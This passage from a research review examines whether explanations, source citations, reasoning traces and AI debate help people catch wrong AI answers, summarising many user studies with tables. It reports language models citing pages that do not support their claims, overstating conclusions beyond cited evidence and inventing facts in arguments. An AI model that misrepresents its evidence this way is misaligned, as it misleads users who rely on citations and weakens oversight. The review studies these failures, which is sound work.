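As predicted, a larger reward also reduced over-reliance in a study of 114 people working on hard mazes, where a correct answer earned either 50 cents or one cent. To measure how much people valued the explanations, another study had 76 people choose repeatedly between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller reward for a maze with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written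 directions. The amounts were small, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most.

In a small exploratory study, the researchers tried to make the AI's errors obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted line stopped when it reached a wall. For another 15, it turned blue beyond the wall, and none of those 15 accepted a wrong answer. However, this depended on a program that could detect where the line crossed a wall, and such a program could reject the route without asking anyone.

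Checking was more conclusive in these studies than it often is in practice. The simulated AI drew an open route whenever its answer was right and a blocked one whenever it was wrong, so participants could tell whether an answer was right by checking its route. The mazes also required no expertise, and some participants enjoyed solving them. People at work may have less time to check answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

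The model is less convincing as an explanation of earlier failures. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations did not reduce over-reliance in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues because the reviews were too easy and the explanations of LSAT questions too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but an easy task or a difficult explanation could account for almost any disappointing result. The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers set how much effort checking took and made most of their predictions in advance.

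### Hard to solve and hard to judge

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, seem to have found the opposite. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's answer above the biography. For 97 of them, LIME also highlighted the words that counted most for and against that answer.

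The researchers measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it without the AI's help. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The difficulty score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people spread their choices evenly over the five professions. It is 0.2 if 84% agree and 0.6 if 52% agree. The experiment included 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified, with scores from 0.1 to 0.66. Each participant classified five of these with the AI's advice, along with 14 that the AI had classified correctly.

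On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased. On the hardest biographies, people who saw highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers, though the evidence of harm is weak. The link between difficulty and the effect of highlights was statistically significant for acceptance of wrong answers (*p* = 0.039) but not for accuracy (*p* = 0.118), and the analysis covered only 14 biographies. Even on easy biographies, people who saw the AI's answer, with or without highlights, chose its wrong answer more often than people who had no AI.

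Zhang and colleagues point out that difficulty here differs from difficulty in the maze studies. A hard maze takes more work, but it has one clear solution that a patient person can find, and a highlighted route removes most of that work. A hard biography takes no more effort to read than an easy one, but it fits several professions, and highlighting a few words does not show which is correct. Similarly, if a surveyor is looking for a warbler hidden in a photograph of a dense hedge, a circle around the bird solves the problem. A circle around the legs won't help when the bird is in plain view but its legs are neither clearly dark nor clearly pale.

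Zhang and colleagues consider their results consistent with Fok and Weld's theory. People can check the AI against an answer they already know on easy decisions, but not on hard ones. But if people already know the answer, the explanation has not made checking take less effort than solving the case. It may just have helped them notice that the AI had relied on a misleading word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such explanations could help people supervise large numbers of easy automated decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation.

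### When an explanation cannot settle the answer

An AI can give a believable explanation for a wrong answer. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the writer's praise for the special effects. The writer does praise the effects, but goes on to call the film terrible. To discover the mistake, a person has to read the whole review, which is as much work as classifying it without the AI.

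An AI can also give a correct answer for a bad reason, as in the architecture experiment. Someone who notices the bad reason still has to solve the case from scratch to check the answer, so the explanation saves no time.

Some answers remain uncertain however good the explanation is. A loan officer can check only that the AI has the facts right and that its risk estimate is reasonable. These checks can prevent some bad decisions, but a borrower may default even if the estimate was sound, so Fok and Weld prefer to judge the officer's strategy rather than the outcome.

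Guo and colleagues dispute the claim that explanations must enable verification to be useful. They argue that less direct information can help people make better use of what they already know. A summary of the AI's accuracy, for example, is the same for every case and can't show whether a particular answer is right. But a surveyor who learns from it that the AI is unreliable on warblers has good reason to look at the bird more carefully. Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light experiment supports this view, since people did better after learning where the AI tended to fail. Fok and Weld could reply that a summary of past accuracy does not explain an answer. That reply would be consistent with their theory, but it would also mean that an explanation is not always the best way to help someone decide.

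### Faithful explanations and checkable ones

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that 8,051 is not prime, without knowing how the AI found those factors. They compare this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account that people often reach an answer by fast intuition, then justify it with slower reasoning. The justification can help someone else check the answer even though it does not describe how the person found it. By contrast, a list of all the weights in a large linear model is completely faithful, but far too long for anyone to use to check a recommendation.

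The best reply is that people often can't check the answer directly, as Fok and Weld themselves emphasise. They may still be able to learn something from how the AI reached it, but only if the explanation is faithful. Fok and Weld describe an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. If the AI really used the mark, that is a good reason to distrust the diagnosis. If it didn't, the highlighting may be a false alarm. Inaccurate highlighting could also hide a real fault by pointing to the lung when the AI had used something else.

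Faithfulness matters even more when people use the same AI repeatedly. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what an AI can and can't do. A doctor who discovers that the system relies on marks outside the lung has reason to be careful with later scans too. An unfaithful explanation might help the doctor check one diagnosis, but it would mislead the doctor about how the system works.

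### When a program does the checking

Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check because each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, but a proof can be too long for anyone to read. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

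Programs checked it much faster. One independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Several other checkers had also accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

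A program can confirm that code proves a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intend. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The post includes a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a properly written statement, although it would not accept a proof of it. The post also reports that OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed so.

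This was less of a problem for the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had examined it carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof appeared. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, so people had to judge only the statement and the definitions behind it.

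Leaving the checking to a program is safe only if the program is reliable. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which people missed errors in AI-generated answers when a language model both supplied supporting information and recommended a verdict. People have much more reason to trust Lean's checkers, because the checkers apply fixed rules and several independent ones reached the same result.

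The proof could be verified without being understood. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four machine checks that found no errors, all complete by November 21. Rubinstein also began writing an account that people could follow, with help from several AI systems. The November 22 version was 265 pages long and did not yet include a proof of the main inequality on which the argument depends.

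## Sources and evidence shown with an AI's answer

Few everyday answers come with a proof that a program can check, but an AI can often cite a *source*, such as a web page, a research paper or a passage from a document. Suppose a surveyor uploads a photograph of a warbler taken in England in December. The AI answers "chiffchaff", adds that willow warblers spend the winter in Africa, and links to a bird atlas. The AI produced the sentence about Africa to support its answer, but the atlas's compilers never saw the photograph, so their entry may contradict the AI, for example by listing willow warblers that stayed in England all winter.

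A source can also contain information that is not in the photograph. But the AI chooses which source to show, and it may pick the one page that supports its answer.

To benefit from the link, the surveyor has to open it, find the entry on willow warblers, and judge whether it supports what the AI said about England in December. The surveyor also has to decide whether the atlas is reliable. Even then, the atlas can confirm only that willow warblers are rare in winter, and this bird could be one of the exceptions.

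### Reading passages or reading an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, made the first systematic comparison of a language model's explanations with passages from a search system. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false, 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling readers, and half of the claims were false. The researchers put 16 people in each of five conditions:

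- The claim alone.
- The claim with the ten paragraphs from Wikipedia that a search system ranked as most relevant.
- The claim with a one-sided explanation, in which the language model GPT-3.5 gave its verdict and the reasons for it.
- The claim with a two-sided explanation, in which GPT-3.5 argued once that the claim was true and once that it was false.
- The claim with both the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

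GPT-3.5 worked from the same ten paragraphs, which raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 59.5% to 78%.

People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with one-sided explanations. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations, compared with 2.53 minutes with passages. However, the results differed depending on whether GPT-3.5 was right about the claim.

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
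|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its one-sided explanation did worse than people who had no help at all. The most common way they caught an error was by noticing that the explanation contradicted itself. People who also had the source passages mostly relied on those to catch errors.

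Two-sided explanations greatly reduced over-reliance, but they also made people less accurate when GPT-3.5 was right. People usually chose whichever argument seemed stronger, and GPT-3.5 could make a false claim sound convincing by inventing a fact. For example, the argument for one false claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, while the argument against it correctly ranked him fifth. Readers could not tell which was right. Sometimes both arguments reached the same conclusion, although the researchers had asked for opposite ones, and people sensibly took this as a clue.

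Neither two-sided explanations nor passages combined with an explanation significantly improved on passages alone. The combination also took the longest, at 2.7 minutes per claim. However, with only 16 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. If GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims people saw, overall accuracy was about 77% with the combination, the highest of the five conditions, and about 69% with two-sided explanations.

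With the accuracies in the table, people do better with one-sided explanations than with passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. A current model would probably judge many more of these claims correctly than GPT-3.5 did, so explanations might now work better on average. People would probably still accept many of the model's errors.

The ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence for about one claim in five. GPT-3.5 was right on 67.6% of those claims, compared with 80.4% of the others, and people who relied on the passages also did worse on them. Reading the same passages as the model therefore gives people little protection against error when the crucial fact is missing.

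*To Believe or Not To Believe*, the experiment mentioned earlier in which people missed errors, made a similar comparison. Its 162 participants checked details that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened species, such as where a study took place. The researchers had deliberately made 30% of these details wrong. Each participant had either the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation by a language model, with 54 people in each group.

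| What people saw | Time per answer | Accuracy | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations clearly accepted more answers. Going by the averages, they accepted about 98% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while people with the full article accepted about 91% and 26%. The two groups were similarly able to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivities of roughly 1.8 and 2.0), so the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept whatever the AI had extracted.

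When checking answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to a species, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. On simple answers, such as a location, the three groups did about equally well. A short extract may be enough to check one fact but not a summary.

### Sources that people are free to ignore

People in these two experiments had little reason to skip the evidence, which was much harder to ignore than a link in a chatbot's answer. Si and colleagues put the passages on the screen, and the researchers in the second experiment excluded responses from people who had not opened the supporting information.

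*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested source links and explanations with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three links from the AI search engine Perplexity, some with both and some with neither. Every participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and received no feedback.

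| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed with right answer | Agreed with wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources led them to agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Persuasion alone therefore can't account for the effect of sources. People with sources were still right only slightly more often than chance. The questions were deliberately hard, and without any support people found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones.

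Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred in only three questions and the researchers had not added them on purpose, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

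Participants opened a link in only 22% to 28% of the tasks that offered them, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. They saw 616 wrong answers with sources and opened at least one link for 154 of these. In about 97 of those 154 cases they still gave Theta's wrong answer, even though the links were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. They answered correctly more often when they opened a source (37.0%) than when they did not (24.2%), although those who chose to click may have been more careful people.

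People are much more likely to read evidence when it is part of the page they are already using. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could click to reveal the two documents the AI had used for each verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty. Nearly two thirds (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

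Explanations made people less likely to open every document. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. But people with explanations did not follow wrong advice significantly more often. The three groups followed between 71% and 76% of the AI's correct verdicts and between 32% and 39% of its wrong ones. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, which may have made the AI's misreadings easier to see.

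Warren and colleagues gave every participant access to the documents, so their experiment can't show how much the evidence itself reduced over-reliance. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so they could reject a wrong verdict without working out the right one. This makes the acceptance rates hard to compare with those in the other experiments.

The experiment showed how difficult it is to judge whether a source is trustworthy. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat them all as reasonably reliable. Many participants were uncomfortable with this and looked for other signs of quality, especially statistics. Some found a document more credible simply because it contained numbers, although unreliable websites can contain plenty of numbers too.

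Newer designs also show the evidence within the answer. In crowd experiments reported in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a citation opened a small window with the steps and results behind a chatbot's claim about a dataset. People who had these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who had no explanation. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the program code, probably because the steps were easier to follow. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers expand the evidence behind a citation in stages. Readers opened the original papers more often with this interface than with an ordinary document chatbot.

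### How often people open citations

Outside experiments, people open citations far less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports how a panel of users responded to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

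Chatbot users rarely leave for other websites either. According to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions between October 2024 and July 2025 led to a visit to an outside site. In July 2025, 1.3% of individual messages did. People also use ChatGPT for tasks that need no sources, such as drafting emails, so these figures understate how often people check factual answers.

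Two studies that asked people to evaluate a chatbot's answers found higher rates of citation checking, but people still left most citations unchecked. ChatGPT had the highest rates of the systems tested in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026). Its users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Users were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate.

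In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. People moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). They had less trust in the answers they checked than in the others. This is probably because people check when they are already suspicious. If so, they are least likely to check wrong answers that are convincing.

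### How often citations support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested the citations of 14 language models that searched the web and wrote reports on 130 questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. A language model made the last two judgements. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of pages supported the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were just below 50%.

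A quick look at such a citation can therefore be misleading. A reader who opens the link and finds a real page about the right subject may feel reassured, but most of the unsupported claims also link to such pages.

Longer searches made the problem worse. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the models' sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

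The exact rates are uncertain. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, although in some models' answers it may have applied only to the last one. They also counted a claim as unsupported when the judging model gave an uncertain verdict. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that automated checkers often disagree about whether a passage supports a claim. An unsupported claim may still be true, but its citation gives the reader no reason to believe it.

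An AI can cite a source that supports its claim and still leave out important evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for conclusions that were stronger than the cited sources, taken together, justified. In one example, an AI concluded that one method of generating images was more promising than another. A paper it cited reported that people preferred images made with the first method, but also that this method scored lower on a standard test. A reader who found only the favourable result would have thought the conclusion was well supported.

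The researchers used language models to collect evidence for and against each conclusion and to rate how far the conclusion overstated that evidence. Every system they tested misleadingly overstated at least 22% of its conclusions. Across the four sets of questions, the rate ranged from 23% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are only approximate, because a person who rated a sample of the same conclusions agreed with 62% of the language models' warnings.

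One cause is that the systems often cite pages they have not opened. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on short extracts in search results, which may omit a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Developers can therefore prevent many of these errors instead of leaving readers to find them.

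### The effect of a citation that nobody opens

The presence of a citation is weak evidence that an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told six models to cite their sources, and the models did so in roughly 85% to 98% of their answers about the news. The models that cited most often were not reliably more accurate. If an AI attaches links to nearly all its answers, right and wrong, seeing a link barely changes the probability that an answer is correct.

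People nevertheless trust answers more when they come with citations. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 adults, representative of the US population, AI-generated search answers on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccination. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Invalid links, some of them broken or invented, had the same effect as valid ones. The links did encourage some checking, since people who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the answers. When the researchers analysed the nine questions separately, the increase was statistically significant for only three of them.

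Ding and colleagues found a similar effect with citations taken at random from other people's questions. People still trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant citations. The page showed each citation only as a number, so people had to move the mouse over it to discover that it was irrelevant, and most did not. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

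Both experiments measured trust rather than reliance, whereas Kim and colleagues measured whether people adopted the answers. When Theta was wrong and people left its links closed, they answered correctly 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% when Theta was wrong and gave no links. There was therefore no sign that unopened links made people accept more wrong answers, although people who knew the right answer may have seen no need to click. But those links led to real and relevant pages. To measure the danger of bad citations directly, researchers would need to attach irrelevant or invented sources to wrong answers and record how many people adopt those answers.

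## Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces before its final answer. Unlike a citation, which leads to evidence from outside the AI, it comes from the same model as the answer, so it can't independently confirm the answer. But it may expose an error. Suppose the trace for a warbler photograph notes that the bird is in shade, its legs look dark and its wing tips look long, and then concludes that it is a chiffchaff. A surveyor who knows that long wing tips are typical of willow warblers would see evidence against the answer. A justification written afterwards would probably have mentioned only the dark legs, which support the answer.

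Developers can also design AI systems to present opposing evidence. A *two-sided explanation* gives arguments for and against an answer in one text. In a *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and reply to each other while a person judges.

### Finding errors in a trace

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to look for errors in a trace. The users found the trace too long and repetitive. Where the model had revised earlier steps, they struggled to connect its conclusions to its premises. Some resorted to searching the web or comparing the steps with what they already knew.

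The researchers then built a tool that splits a trace into steps, looks for evidence on the factual claims, and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. Sixteen people tried it and spoke favourably of it in interviews, but interviews can't show whether it would improve their decisions.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people notice errors in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 crowd workers saw a picture and a short text about someone's behaviour, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. In some cases the researchers had altered the reasoning by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail.

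| Error in the reasoning | Share of people who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, perhaps because every remaining sentence can still be true. They were also the most common kind of error the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

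Park and colleagues conclude that people's trust mostly reflects whether they agree with the verdict, because ratings of trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.82). But trust was about a point lower when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, so people did respond to its content. However, participants had just been asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which ordinary chatbot users are not.

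Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 39%. This analysis also included reasoning that contained no errors, so the wording may have made people less willing to report errors but no worse at noticing them.

People can also report an error without having found the real one. To detect this, the study design in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) has participants pick out the faulty step as well.

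Even a real error in the trace does not prove that the answer is wrong. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models only on valid reasoning for school-level mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' correct answers still came with invalid traces, so a reader who rejected every answer with a flawed trace would have rejected those correct answers too.

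People also misjudge how a model uses its own trace. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted one sentence at a time from traces for simple mathematics problems and had the model continue from the altered text. If a later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. Eighty university graduates then tried to identify which of four sentences a given later sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

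In one problem, about a runner who does 60-metre sprints, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." It did not depend on the earlier sentence that gave the distance, presumably because the model could still find the distance in the question. Few readers would have guessed this, but they could check the arithmetic without knowing it. The result is a good reason not to treat a trace as an account of how the model works, but it doesn't show that traces are useless for judging answers.

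### An experiment with problems that people could not solve

Palod and colleagues tested directly whether reasoning traces help people judge answers. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the highly competitive entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, because participants in many earlier experiments could solve the problems themselves and ignore the explanations. Their own participants had finished secondary school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems.

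The model DeepSeek R1 produced all the answers. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer only.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, explained in up to 250 words why the answer was correct.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect.
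- The answer with a summary of R1's reasoning trace by a third model, GPT-4o-mini.
- The answer with R1's full trace.

Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, so accepting every answer would have earned them only half of the possible bonus.

The sensitivities in the table are *d′* values calculated from the acceptance rates with the formula in "Measuring whether an explanation informs or only persuades."

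| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy of judgements | Sensitivity | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 40.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
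| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | 41.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was about the same as that of people who saw two-sided explanations. These figures don't support the paper's conclusions that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improve sensitivity.

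The full trace and two-sided explanations differed mainly in how readily people accepted answers. The response criterion, which is lower when people accept answers more readily, was −0.39 with the full trace, −0.19 with two-sided explanations and −0.18 with the answer only. Two-sided explanations therefore seem to have helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones without making them more willing to accept answers.

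Palod and colleagues also report that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but by that definition false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge. That is plausible, because half of the answers were wrong, so accepting answers at random would give a rate of 50%, close to the 47.3% in the group that saw no explanation.

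#### How strong the evidence is

Most of these differences are small given how few people took part. Judging from the percentages, two groups had 24 people instead of 25. People who saw only the answer accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers, and those who saw two-sided explanations accepted 45 of 96. The difference of seven percentage points is about one standard error, even if the judgements are treated as independent.

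The paper's appendix compares two-sided explanations with each of the other conditions, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. With two-sided explanations, people accepted fewer wrong answers than with one-sided explanations (*p* = 0.017) and judged more accurately than with the answer only (*p* = 0.032). They also accepted fewer wrong answers than with the answer only, but this reduction was not significant (*p* = 0.156). There was no sign of a difference in accuracy between two-sided explanations and the full trace (*p* = 0.933).

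Simpler comparisons in the same appendix do not confirm those two results. In one, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy over the answer-only condition is −2.6 to 17.0 percentage points, which includes zero. The statistical model's intervals are narrower than they would be if every judgement were independent. Allowing for repeated judgements by the same people should normally widen them, so the model's *p*-values are probably too small. The experiment suggests that several kinds of explanation may help people who can't solve a problem, but it can't establish which kind is best.

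The ranking would also depend on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right answers and wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with the full trace, 71% with one-sided explanations and 66% with two-sided ones. They would judge 90% correctly if they accepted every answer. These figures are not predictions, because people would probably accept more answers from an AI they knew to be that good. But an experiment in which half the answers are wrong favours any design that makes people more reluctant to accept them.

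#### People who knew more and people who knew less

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table gives the accuracy of their judgements and, in brackets, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Already knew the answer | Thought they might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
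| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |

People who already knew the answer were most accurate without an explanation. Two-sided explanations worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. For people who could not solve it, the group most relevant to the decision setting, the full trace did slightly better on both measures.

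The differences within each column are uncertain because each group of 25 people is split three ways. The first column may include very few judgements, since 61.5% and 76.9% match 8 and 10 correct out of 13.

#### Explanations that people found helpful

After judging each answer, participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided explanations, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of full traces. Participants found the one-sided explanations helpful more often than the traces that led to the answers, even though a different model wrote the explanations after each answer was complete.

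When people found a full trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Palod and colleagues point out that accuracy was higher in the second case because most of those answers were wrong, so people did well by rejecting them.

People found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Since half of the answers were wrong, finding a trace helpful should have raised the probability that the answer was right from 50% to 55%. People accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, much more than that evidence justified. The order of the questions may have exaggerated the pattern, though, because someone who had just accepted an answer might have been more inclined to call its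 reasoning helpful.

A full trace may give readers clues that a summary removes. One user in Chen and colleagues' survey looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Repetition and reversals may be more common when a problem is hard for the model, and a 250-word summary can leave them out. As expected, sensitivity was lower with summaries (0.39) than with full traces (0.57), but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, it matters because users of the leading commercial systems see something closer to the summary.

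Making a trace easier to read could also make wrong answers more persuasive. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites earlier research in which highlighting parts of a trace had this effect but also helped people recognise right answers.

### Debate and consultancy

In a two-sided explanation, one model writes both arguments, with no replies between them. In a debate, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers and reply to each other over several rounds, and a person decides which answer is right. If one system makes a false claim, the other has a reason to expose it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

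Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI makes the best case it can for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong about half the time. The judge can normally ask questions.

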